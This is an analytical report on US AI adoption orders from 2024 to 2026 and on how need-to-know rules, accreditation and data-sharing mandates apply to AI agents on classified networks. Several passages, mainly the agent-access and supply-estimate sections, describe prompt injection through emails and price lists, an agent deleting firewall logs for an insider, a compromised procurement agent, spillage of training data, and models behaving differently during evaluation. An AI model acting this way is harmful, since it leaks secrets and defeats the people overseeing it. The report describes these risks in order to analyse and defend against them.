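# Speed-of-adoption orders, the China competition argument, and security limits on AI agents in US defense

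## Need to know, need to share, and the checks an AI agent must pass

Under the US government's need-to-know rule, a person or system gets classified information only if a specific duty requires it, even with a security clearance. The opposing presumption, need to share, is that information should reach all cleared users who could benefit from it, and that anyone who refuses a request should have to justify the refusal. US defense policy has shifted between the two for more than twenty years, usually after a failure that officials blamed on too much of one or the other.

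AI has reopened the question of when to restrict information and when to share it. Since October 2024, the White House and the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, called the Department of War in its own documents since September 2025) have issued a series of adoption orders, which direct agencies to field AI faster. In several of them, officials describe security reviews and refusals to share data as delays that help China. Officials also want to field AI agents, which retrieve data and act on it over several steps with little human input. The rules on secrets were written for human readers, and it is not obvious how they apply to agents.

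### Who may see a secret

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the rules that Pentagon security policy implements. Officials classify information as Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably cause damage to national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. A person must meet three conditions to see any of this information. An agency head or delegate must have found them eligible, which is what people ordinarily mean by a clearance. They must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. They must also have a need to know, which the order defines as needing "specific classified information" to perform or assist in a lawful government function. Need to know therefore limits a cleared person to particular items within the level their clearance covers. An older order, *Access to Classified Information* (Executive Order 12968 of 1995),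 likewise requires every employee given access to be eligible and have a need to know.

The holder of a paper document decides whether someone needs to know what is in it, and must confirm that person's identity, clearance and need before handing it over. *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012), the Department of Defense's manual on information security, also makes local security officials responsible for limiting access to cleared people with a need to know. On a network, an administrator or data owner sets permissions in advance for groups of users, and software applies them to each request. Access then depends on a guess about what a group will want rather than a judgement about one person and one item. These guesses tend to be generous because users complain about having too little access but not about having too much.

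Obama's order tells agencies both to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the three conditions and to adopt procedures against unnecessary access. One agency may pass on another's information without asking, unless the originator has marked it as needing prior consent. The whole Pentagon counts as a single agency for that purpose, with an exception for intelligence sources and methods. So an Army office that wants to keep ordinary logistics data from the Navy gets little help from the originator's right of consent and has to argue that the Navy user does not need the data.

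### Towards sharing, and back

The modern case for sharing comes from the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. It concluded in 2004 that officials risked punishment for disclosing too much but not for sharing too little. It proposed a network for sharing information across agencies. It also wanted agencies to feel "a duty to the information" they collected rather than ownership of it, as quoted by the Center for Public Integrity. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created a director of national intelligence and required steps towards sharing terrorism-related information.

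The slogan "need to share" caught on at once, and its early advocates meant it to include controls. Less than two weeks after the Commission reported, Dempsey (2004) testified to the House for a task force of the Markle Foundation. The testimony, *Moving from 'Need to Know' to 'Need to Share'*, combined the proposed sharing network with privacy guidelines, internal oversight and oversight by Congress.

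A series of leaks followed. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables and large files of military reports. The State Department had shared the cables over the military's Secret network, and it cut that connection after the disclosures. In 2011 President Obama issued an order on safeguarding classified networks and set up a task force on insider threats. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered systems for the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large body of Top Secret files he had copied. The agency then began requiring two people for some administrators' work. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician arrested in 2023, had posted intelligence reports to an online chat group. His job was to keep the network running, which did not require him to read the intelligence it carried.

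All three held clearances and could open far more than their duties required. The leaks were failures in how the networks applied need to know, and they do not show that the Commission was wrong about the harm of withholding information. The government also did not respond only with restrictions. Obama signed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in October 2010, months after WikiLeaks began to publish Manning's files, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

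### What the other gates check

Need to know is one of several security gates. A security gate is any check that a system must pass before officials field it, or that a request must pass before an owner releases data. Most of the other gates apply to the system rather than to whoever reads the data.

The impact level (IL) concerns where data may be held. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network infrastructure, sorts cloud services into four levels. IL2 covers unclassified information that needs no special control. IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, and IL5 covers the part of it that needs extra protection, along with unclassified national security systems. IL6 covers information classified up to Secret, and only government clouds that stand alone or connect to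 Secret networks qualify for it. The guide defines no level above IL6, but officials also refer to an Impact Level 7. The War Department used the term when it announced agreements with eight AI companies for its IL6 and IL7 networks, and Breaking Defense (2026) describes it as semi-official.

Accreditation is the security review of a particular system, and it has two stages when the system runs on a commercial cloud. The provider first obtains a provisional authorization, which under DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* applies to one cloud service and not to the whole company. The program manager who builds on that service then completes a separate review of what the provider does not secure, including the configuration, user logins, applications and encryption keys. A named authorizing official then decides whether to accept the remaining risks. That decision is the authorization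 to operate, or ATO. DISA disclaims any promise that its recommended settings make a system completely secure. The reviewers can establish that a system is able to restrict files by user, but the people who set the restrictions are responsible for matching them to users' actual duties.

Reciprocity means that one organisation accepts another's accreditation instead of repeating the review. The accepting official only has to decide whether the earlier review fits the new use. This can save work, because offices that use the same data center don't each need to inspect it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, markets its provisional authorization as reusable and as a way to shorten a customer's own assessment. But DISA points out that a system built on a cloud service inherits the provider's remaining risk as well as its controls. It is also harder to judge whether an earlier review fits for an agent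 than for a server, because the same software poses different risks when connected to different data.

Pre-deployment testing examines an agent's behaviour because a language model's conduct depends on what it reads and can't be checked by reviewing settings, as a firewall's can. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with help from the US National Security Agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends trying agents in a sandbox (a sealed copy of the working environment) before release, having red teams attack them, and repeating the evaluation at different levels of autonomy and with different tools. The agencies acknowledge that such testing is still weak, because small changes of wording can alter a result, some models behave differently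 during evaluation, and gaps in current methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

The Pentagon cannot abolish need to know on its own, because the requirement comes from presidential orders. But it can rewrite the departmental instruction under which DISA issues its cloud guides.

### How an agent gets in

An AI agent is an AI system that is given a goal, then retrieves data, uses tools and acts over several steps with little human input. A chatbot that answers from its training is not an agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a working cycle that runs roughly as follows: the agent receives instructions, fetches material that the instructions seem to call for, passes it to a language model, perhaps fetches more,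 then acts or returns an answer. So after the user has finished typing, the agent itself chooses much of what it reads.

An AI agent can reach files through its user's credentials. This is the simplest arrangement, since existing permissions still apply, but it makes old, loose permissions matter more. An officer who can technically open a hundred thousand files may open thirty in a week, while an agent using that officer's login can search all of them to answer a routine question. Unless the system records the agent separately, the log will show only the officer.

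The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners prefer to give each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, an entry in a register, and the least access its task requires. An administrator can then let the agent see less than its user may see. If an agent has more access than its user, the user may be able to exploit that access, a problem security engineers call a confused deputy. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, although the insider had no right to delete them.

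A third route is a shared data platform, which gathers the contents of many databases and answers the agent's queries from the combined store. The original owners no longer see each request, so their restrictions apply only if the platform copied them along with the data and checks them at every query. The agencies warn about systems that check permissions only at startup and keep relying on that approval after it is out of date.

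How need to know applies to AI agents is unsettled. The three conditions in Obama's order apply to "a person", and an agent can neither hold a clearance nor sign a nondisclosure agreement. An agent fits better under the order's definition of an automated information system, which must prevent access by unauthorized persons. On that interpretation, the person who receives the answer must have a need to know, but the agent need not. Yet the order defines access as the "ability or opportunity" to gain knowledge of classified information. A user whose agent can search a database arguably has the opportunity to learn everything in it. If so, officials have to apply the rule when they set the agent's permissions, because checking the finished answer would be too late.

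Booth and colleagues also leave the technical questions open. They ask how to set the least access an agent needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable", and how to tell whether a user may see what an agent has assembled from many sources. NCCoE, the NIST center that published their draft, now has a summary of the replies on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and still invites comments there.

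Unlike human readers, agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which they follow text hidden in the material they read as if it were an instruction. For instance, an attacker might hide a command in an email so that an agent sorting the inbox downloads malicious software.

### A supply estimate under two grants

A brigade's logistics officer, cleared to Secret and working on an IL6 network, might ask an agent to draft an estimate of the fuel, ammunition and spare parts the brigade will need for a three-week deployment. The officer's superiors could give the agent narrow or broad access.

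| Item | Narrow grant | Broad grant | Gate that governs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and consumption records | This brigade's | Every unit's in the command | Need to know, as the data owner applies it |
| Operation plan | Dates, route and headcount, which a planner extracts | The full plan with annexes | Need to know |
| Intelligence reports on the route | None | All Secret reports on the network | Need to know, and the originator's consent where marked |
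| Staff email and shared folders | None | Full search | Need to know, through permissions that accreditation shows the system can enforce |
| Top Secret material | None | None | Clearance and impact level |
| Suppliers' price lists | One file that a person has checked | Every incoming file | The ATO's conditions on connections; testing for prompt injection |
| Writing | One draft folder | Stock records, messages, orders | The ATO's limits on what the agent may change; testing of its behaviour |
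| Distribution of the estimate | The officer only | A standing mailing list | Classification review, then each reader's need to know |

Under both the narrow and the broad grant, clearance and impact level block only Top Secret material. Everything else the agent might read is Secret or below, and the officer's clearance covers it. Need to know keeps the other brigades' records and the full plan out of the narrow grant, but nobody has checked need to know for each item under the broad grant.

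The rows on writing matter most when something goes wrong. If a supplier's price list contains a hidden instruction to copy the brigade's movement dates into the remarks field of each order, an agent with the narrow grant can at worst spoil a draft that the officer will read. An agent with the broad grant can place the orders, which may reveal the dates to the supplier. The closest case in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, also hypothetical, is a procurement agent with wide access to finance systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the organisation reviewed only once. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access, alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took the actions. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks for now, which seems to rule out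 this estimate on a Secret network under either grant.

Even an agent working as intended can produce a document more sensitive than its sources. Under the executive order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. A delivery date, a fuel total and the name of a depot may each be harmless, but an estimate that combines them can show where a brigade is going and when. Anyone who summarises classified documents must also carry their markings forward and, if there are several documents, list them. An officer can check that work for five sources, but if the agent has used five hundred, the officer's signature gives little assurance that the markings are correct.

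The narrow grant also hides useful information from the agent, such as a neighbouring brigade's spare fuel or an intelligence report that a bridge on the route is unusable, and the officer may not know enough to ask for it. This is a small-scale version of the 9/11 Commission's complaint that the holder of a report cannot always tell who would benefit from it. The allied agencies recommend starting with little access and widening it as operators learn how the agent behaves. For one agent, a data owner spends a few minutes on each request to see more. A command with thousands of agents would soon want to approve such requests by category, which is how permissions on its networks became so loose.

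## White House orders from October 2024 to June 2026

President Joe Biden signed the first of the adoption orders, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), on October 24, 2024. It covered AI in national security systems, the government computer systems that carry classified information or support military and intelligence work. President Donald Trump rescinded it on June 5, 2026, and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called NSM-25 an outdated document that had burdened the adoption of AI.

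The two memoranda are more alike than the fact sheet suggests. Both presidents told agencies to field AI faster and cited competition with other states as a reason. They differed mainly on what an agency must do before it starts using a system, and Trump left officials to write most of the details of those requirements later.

### Speed in the 2024 memorandum

Near the top of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not act with "responsible speed". In the same sentence, he warned that it would also lose ground if it failed to make American AI safe, secure and trustworthy. Biden thus accepted that delay could help a rival, but he did not argue, as supporters of the competition argument do, that security gates cause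 the delay and do more harm than good.

Biden treated slow approval as a problem. Every agency that used AI on national security systems had to take all appropriate steps to "accelerate responsible approval" of AI systems and to speed up accreditation of the larger systems that contained them. A working group led by the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to recommend faster ways to buy AI while keeping checks on safety. But Biden set no target for faster accreditation, so an agency could formally comply without shortening any reviews.

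Biden's White House wanted several agencies to share the same general-purpose AI systems while keeping "appropriate controls on sensitive data". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had to consider "classification and compartmentalization" when they revised their AI policies. Biden did not explain whether he thought that those rules were hindering AI or that AI might bypass them.

Biden was more specific about leaks. AI systems had already extracted information from redacted and anonymized records, so he asked the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to consider whether their existing controls would prevent this. He also listed data spillage among the risks that agency heads had to monitor and reduce. An AI model can reveal parts of its training data, so a model trained on Secret reports may expose them if someone runs it on an unclassified network.

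### The 2024 framework's conditions

SecurityWeek reported that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the policy as the country's first strategy for both using AI in national security and managing its risks. Most of the risk management was in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Its strictest conditions applied to "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output would be a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, safety or rights.

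Before such a use, an agency had to write an assessment of the risks and benefits, including whether AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It then had to test the system in a realistic setting, and it could not use the system unless the test confirmed that it worked and that its risks were under control. Where practicable, officials who had not helped to develop the system also had to evaluate it. Agencies had 180 days, until late April 2025, to start following these practices.

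The framework also banned nine uses of AI, some outright and others unless agencies took stated precautions. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. They also could not circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader.

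Each agency's Chief AI Officer, a senior official who managed its use of AI, could waive a testing or oversight practice for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. One permitted reason was an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", which an official under pressure to move quickly could interpret very broadly. But the officer had to make the decision personally, justify it in writing, and report it to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. Departments had to publish the number of waivers every year.

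The framework promoted AI use as well as restricting it. Chief AI Officers, who could stop a system, also had to "identify and remove barriers" to responsible use, and the White House listed data access among the things they should improve.

The framework did little to enforce need to know. It sorted AI systems by the decisions they influence rather than the files they can open. An agent that drafts a brigade's supply estimate matches none of the activities the framework presumed to be high impact. An agency could still have classified the agent as high impact under the general definition, since a leaked movement plan is a risk to national security. Even then, the required practices did not specifically limit what the agent could read.

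### Three documents from 2025

On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's general executive order on AI. NSM-25, which had carried out one section of that order, remained in force. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It committed the government to sustaining American dominance in AI and gave White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, so that agencies could suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. The order had no clause on who may see data, but it affected safeguards because the review cast doubt on the 2024 practices three months before agencies had to begin following them.

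In March 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14243 to eliminate information silos. It required agency heads to give officials designated by the president or the agency head full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records and computer systems to find waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies had 30 days to rescind or change guidance that blocked the sharing of unclassified information within the government.

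The order applied a strong form of "need to share" because it treated the refusal to share as the fault and gave the owner of the records little room to object. Its reach was narrower than its name suggests. It dealt with fraud, not AI or military operations, and did not open classified records. It did cover controlled unclassified information, which an AI agent could combine into something that officials would classify.

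The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Trump's White House describes its three pillars as accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure and leading in international AI diplomacy. The plan treated slow adoption by large organizations as a bottleneck, even where good models were available. It recommended that every federal employee whose work could benefit from a frontier language model have access to one. For the Pentagon, it recommended aggressive adoption, a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, regular comparisons of how far American and rival security agencies had adopted AI, and further work on the Pentagon's responsible AI guidance. These recommendations were not binding without further orders. The Pentagon issued its own AI strategy in January 2026 and announced its agreements with the eight AI companies in May.

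### The four pillars of NSPM-11

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents for slowing adoption while competitors kept fielding AI. He does not identify the reviews that caused the delay or estimate how long they took. Neither Trump nor Biden names China in his statement of policy, although China is the rival American officials usually have in mind.

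Trump's policy has four pillars. Under *adoption*, agencies must find missions where AI would help and eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Under *adaptation*, they should use commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and build their own where security or the mission requires it. Under *assurance*, AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no company may be able to disable or materially change a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. Under *accountability*, commanders and agency heads are responsible for keeping the use of AI lawful.

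| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | The US may lose ground if it is slow or if its AI is unsafe | Rivals kept fielding AI while bureaucracy slowed the US |
| Speed | "Responsible speed" | The most advanced models "without delay" |
| Accreditation and barriers | Accelerate responsible approval and accreditation | Eliminate "unnecessary barriers"; no mention of accreditation |
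| Testing | Before any high-impact use, with independent evaluation where practicable | For AI systems generally, with no stated point at which it must happen |
| Prohibited uses | Nine, including removing humans from critical steps in nuclear decisions | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Who answers for failures | Agency heads, Chief AI Officers and the human chain of command, with governance boards overseeing use | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
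| Waivers | For skipping a safety practice: up to a year, renewable, reported in three days | For keeping a vendor that breaches the policy: up to a year, reported in 30 days |

The clause on barriers could have a large effect or almost none, because Trump does not define "unnecessary" or name the official who decides. An authorizing official who thinks a security review is necessary can keep it and still obey the memorandum, but a superior who disagrees can cite the same clause to demand an ATO by the end of the week.

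Trump's NSPM-11 applies testing requirements more broadly than the framework it replaced. It requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, for AI systems across the national security agencies, not only for high-impact uses. The supply-estimate agent would fall under that rule. The measures must protect confidentiality, among other qualities. But Biden's framework barred agencies from using high-impact systems that had not been shown to be safe enough, and Trump's memorandum has no equivalent rule.

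The two presidents also used waivers for different purposes. An agency needed one in 2024 to skip a safeguard, but in 2026 it needs one to keep doing business with a company that has repeatedly acted against the policy. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Council on Foreign Relations fellows Nguyen and Horowitz connect this change to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which they say refused to drop contractual bans on using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

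Trump's rule against changes by vendors has a sensible military purpose, since a company should not be able to switch off a tool in the middle of an operation. But it may also complicate security, because a vendor that discovers a new form of prompt injection might need the government's approval before changing the model to resist it. How long approval takes will depend on contracts that officials have not yet written.

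Commanders bear more responsibility for failures than they did before. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the department's position that responsibility for lawful use rests with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That position makes clear who is to blame but not how an officer should check an agent's work, and Trump's memorandum has no rule specifically for AI agents.

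### Data and model exchanges across enclaves

Under NSPM-11's main instruction on sharing, the director of national intelligence, the secretary of war, the secretary of energy and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to start joint exchanges of AI data and models for missions that several agencies share. The exchanges had to be "accessible across multiple enclaves". An enclave is a network, or part of one, with its own security boundary.

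The sentence leaves the need-to-know rule in place. Trump's White House requires the data exchanges to be consistent with existing authorities, which include Obama's order on classified information. Like any shared data platform, an exchange could comply with that order by keeping the owners' restrictions attached to their files.

Exchanging models makes it harder to control who sees classified records. An administrator can give a file to one reader and withhold it from another, but cannot withhold a single report from a model that has already learned from it. If the Army trains a model on its own Secret records and offers it to other agencies, anyone who queries the model might extract those records. Biden had told agency heads to watch for this kind of leak, known as spillage. Trump rescinded that instruction in the same document that ordered the exchange of models. The term "spillage"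 appears in NSPM-11's definition of "AI incident response", but in none of its published instructions. It may appear in the classified annex that Trump also ordered.

Trump let the officials who design the exchanges decide whether to prevent the problem. They can still do so, for example by sharing only models that were never trained on restricted data.

### The September and October deadlines

The 90-day deadlines in NSPM-11 fell on September 3, 2026 and the 120-day deadlines on October 3. The most important for security were these:

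| Due | Task | Officials responsible | Required step |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; director of the Office of Management and Budget | Issue it |
| September 3 | Update of Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons | Secretary of war | Issue it |
| October 3 | Strategy and guidance setting baseline AI security practices | Director of national intelligence; secretary of war; NSA director | Develop it and submit it for White House review |
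| October 3 | Standard test methods | Secretary of war, through the NSA director; director of national intelligence | Submit them for White House review |
| October 3 | Data and model exchanges | The same officials, with the secretary of energy | Start them |

It is unclear whether officials had met any of these deadlines by December 2026. Three months after the governance policy and the weapons directive were due, there was no public report that either had been issued. That is weak evidence of a missed deadline, because officials may circulate such documents internally or classify parts of them. The October tasks are even harder to track from outside, because officials can meet the deadline for test methods by sending a draft to the White House and can "start" an exchange without moving much data through it.

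Trump scheduled one safeguard, the governance policy, for a month before the model exchanges. But the security practices and test methods were due on the same day as the exchanges, and only as submissions for review. Agencies could therefore start exchanging models on schedule while the rules for securing and testing those models were still drafts.

Biden's timetable partly shared this weakness. He ordered faster accreditation from the first day but gave the NSA director 150 days to issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI. The difference is that his framework already specified what agencies should test for and when they should stop.

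The Pentagon may not have had enough staff to apply either president's rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. The auditors also found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 responsible AI plan were incomplete in April 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that they had other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI.

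The council's gap began while Biden was still president and covered the date the 2024 practices took effect. So Trump's memorandum rescinded written rules that the Pentagon had limited capacity to carry out. The audit shows missing staff and unfinished work, but it does not show that a particular AI system leaked data or malfunctioned.

### Whether assurance is built in

The administration says NSPM-11 speeds up adoption and makes AI safer to use, citing its requirements for robust, controllable systems and the responsibility of commanders. It also faults the 2024 memorandum for "ideological mandates" and for making the military dependent on single vendors. The first complaint presumably refers to provisions such as the one asking Chief AI Officers to promote equity and inclusion. Support for the second is hard to find in the text, since Biden wanted simpler procurement so that more companies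 could compete. That complaint may fairly describe what agencies later bought, but the fact sheet gives no evidence of it.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, makes a more detailed case in his half of a joint article with Horowitz. He argues that Trump requires speed and safeguards together. The government depends on models it did not build, so it needs leverage over the companies and its own means of checking their products. NSPM-11 provides for both through contract terms, standard test methods and a dedicated test range. Nguyen contrasts this with Biden's reliance on voluntary testing through NIST, a civilian agency. But Biden left the testing of AI for the government's own national security use to the agencies that would use it, which weakens the contrast. Nguyen also reads the new standard as requiring tests before deployment, which is a reasonable hope for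 the coming policy but goes beyond what Trump wrote.

Outside government, Giovanni Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomed the plan to update military AI policy and recruit technical staff. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and the other contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations article, sees more continuity than change between the two memoranda. He doubts that the administration will carry out the accountability provisions as written.

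The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that Trump removed Biden's framework, which gave agencies concrete steps, and put no equivalent in its place. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) criticizes the memorandum for assuming that speed and safety can be "parallel processes rather than sequential gates", and finds the enforcement of its civil liberties provisions weak. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a rapid update of its weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, shortened testing.

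As critics have pointed out, Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on June 5, but the replacement policy was not due until September 3. For at least those 90 days, agencies had a general presidential instruction to test AI but no longer had the 2024 framework's detailed conditions. Accreditation, need-to-know rules and the existing weapons directive still applied. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* also required cybersecurity for national security systems to match or exceed the rules for other federal systems.

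The eventual governance policy could restore much of what the framework contained. Trump's White House asks for the policy to be consistent, "to the extent appropriate", with the rules for civilian agencies, which already require testing before high-impact uses. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that officials will turn the four pillars into contract requirements, and companies that ignore those requirements can lose business.

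Trump could have avoided the gap by leaving the old framework in force until the new policy was ready. If the administration saw the framework as the obstacle, it had a reason to remove it at once, but that reason depends on how much delay the 2024 tests were causing, and neither the memorandum nor the fact sheet includes a figure.

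## The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy: who must justify a refusal to share data

Five months before Trump signed NSPM-11, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including data sharing, ATOs and testing. The order appears in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. Hegseth also tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He describes a race against adversaries, although the unclassified text never names China.

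In the memo, Hegseth changed who decides on access to data. He authorized the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs the Pentagon's department-wide AI and data programs, to direct the release of any department data to "cleared users with valid purpose", consistent with security guidelines. Anyone who denies a CDAO request must justify the denial to the under secretary for research and engineering within seven days.

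In a speech three days later, Hegseth said, "Data hoarding is now a national security risk" (quoted by Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). He complained that too much military data was kept in separate programs where operators, engineers and companies could not see it.

### The data decrees of 2021

The Pentagon had ordered wide data sharing before. In the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021), Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks declared all of the department's data an "enterprise resource" and issued five "data decrees." Offices had to share data as widely as possible, list it in a common catalog, and make it available through interfaces that other software could read. They also had to store it in a form that did not depend on particular hardware or software. The fifth decree required good security, including access management,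 encryption and monitoring.

Hicks gave the department's chief data officer access to all of its data. But when one office refused to share data with another, the chief data officer could only "facilitate the adjudication" of the dispute. The Defense Innovation Board (2024), a panel of outside advisers, later found that access to data was still the central obstacle to using it across the department. The board blamed unfocused implementation for the difficulty of carrying out the decrees.

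Hegseth therefore had some evidence that telling offices to share data was not enough. His memo orders the CDAO to enforce all five decrees, including the one on security, but the memo's new powers and deadlines all support data sharing.

### One request, before and after

Suppose a CDAO team is building an agent to draft supply estimates and wants a Navy command's fuel and spare-parts records, which are classified Secret. The table shows what happens to the request under each memo.

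| Step | Under the 2021 memo | Under the 2026 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the records | The team searches a catalog that may not list them | The Navy had to send the CDAO its current catalog by February 8, 2026 |
| Asking for them | The team persuades the command that it needs them | The CDAO gives a valid purpose and may direct the release |
| Refusing | The command may refuse, with no deadline for giving reasons | The command must justify a refusal within seven days |
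| Settling the dispute | The chief data officer helps the two sides to reach a decision | The under secretary must "remediate or escalate to the Deputy Secretary" |
| If neither side gives way | The Navy keeps the records unless the team can persuade a common superior | The deputy secretary has the dispute on his desk |

In 2021 the team had to justify sharing, and delay favored the command. Since January 2026 the command has had to justify a refusal to the research under secretary, who has no duty to protect the Navy's records. The research under secretary also supervises the team making the request, because the deputy secretary moved the CDAO under that office in August 2025 (CDAO, 2025). The under secretary for intelligence and security, who oversees the department's security policy, has no stated role in the dispute. Hegseth does not list upholding the refusal as a possible outcome, although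 requiring a justification implies that some justifications are good enough.

The rule has gaps that favor data owners. It covers only requests from the CDAO, so it doesn't help a brigade's logistics officer who asks the Navy directly unless the CDAO takes up the request. It also applies to denials and sets no deadline for a first answer, so a command that keeps postponing its answer has arguably not denied the request. The CDAO would then have to direct the release to end the delay.

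Some data is unavailable even when its owner is willing to share it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts left the rights with vendors. They also say the department has no unified architecture through which frontier models could reach operational data. An under secretary can overrule a reluctant data owner in a week, but that does not fix either problem.

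The best argument for the seven-day rule draws on the 9/11 Commission's complaint about incentives. A data owner who must explain a refusal to an under secretary has a reason to share. The rule also creates a reviewable written record. A security officer who knows why a file is restricted should usually be able to explain the restriction within a week.

Wrongly sharing data is harder to correct than wrongly refusing to share it, because the under secretary can reverse a bad refusal the following week, but nobody can reliably recall records once other people and systems have copied them. Some good reasons for refusing are hard to write down quickly. For example, fuel records might reveal a ship's movements when combined with other data the agent can read, but the Navy command may not know what else the agent can read. Hegseth did not require the CDAO to explain in writing why it needs each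 part of the data it requests.

There is no public count of the CDAO's data requests, the refusals or the decisions on them. Data owners may be agreeing to share before anyone invokes the rule, or they may be ignoring it.

### "Valid purpose" and need to know

In the unclassified memo, Hegseth requires releases to follow security guidelines, which include Obama's order on classified information. The Navy's records can therefore lawfully go only to people who need those specific records for their work, although the memo never uses the phrase "need to know".

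But a valid purpose can be broad. Improving supply forecasts is a valid purpose, and every stock record in the Navy might improve them slightly. If officials treat "valid purpose" as another name for need to know, the CDAO must still ask which records the agent requires. Under a looser reading, one legitimate use could justify releasing a whole database.

Even under the stricter interpretation, the holder of the records no longer decides whether to share them. When the CDAO directs a release for its own project, it is in effect judging its own need for the data. The CDAO may understand better than a Navy command how the data would help the rest of the department, but the command is more likely to know which line in a fuel record reveals a submarine's patrol.

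In his speech, Hegseth promised to open up "all appropriate data", according to GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI*. That is narrower than the memo's "any" data, but he did not say who decides what is appropriate. A new department-wide data strategy might settle the question, but Air Force officials still described it as pending in April 2026, in the Department of the Air Force's *DAF Data Strategy*.

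Some critics think the memo abolishes data ownership altogether. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes one of them, Dalton, who argues that the release power does this when combined with another Hegseth order requiring AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Dalton is partly right, since a command that must justify each refusal to an under secretary no longer fully controls its records. But the contract clause adds little to the argument, because Hegseth introduced it to stop AI companies from restricting what the military does with their models, and it does not in itself entitle a contractor to use military data for any lawful purpose.

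### Intelligence data

Hegseth told the under secretary for intelligence and security to give intelligence data "parallel treatment" and to establish "exploitation pathways" for it within 30 days, the same deadline other offices had for delivering their catalogs. The instruction comes between the order on catalogs and the release power, and most naturally means that intelligence offices must catalog their data and open routes for AI systems to use it, with their own under secretary in charge rather than the CDAO.

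The next sentence, however, gives the CDAO power over "any" department data, with no exception for intelligence. If that includes intelligence reports, the CDAO could request them, and the seven-day rule would apply to a refusal. The research under secretary would then judge whether a report might expose a source, possibly without being allowed to know who the source is.

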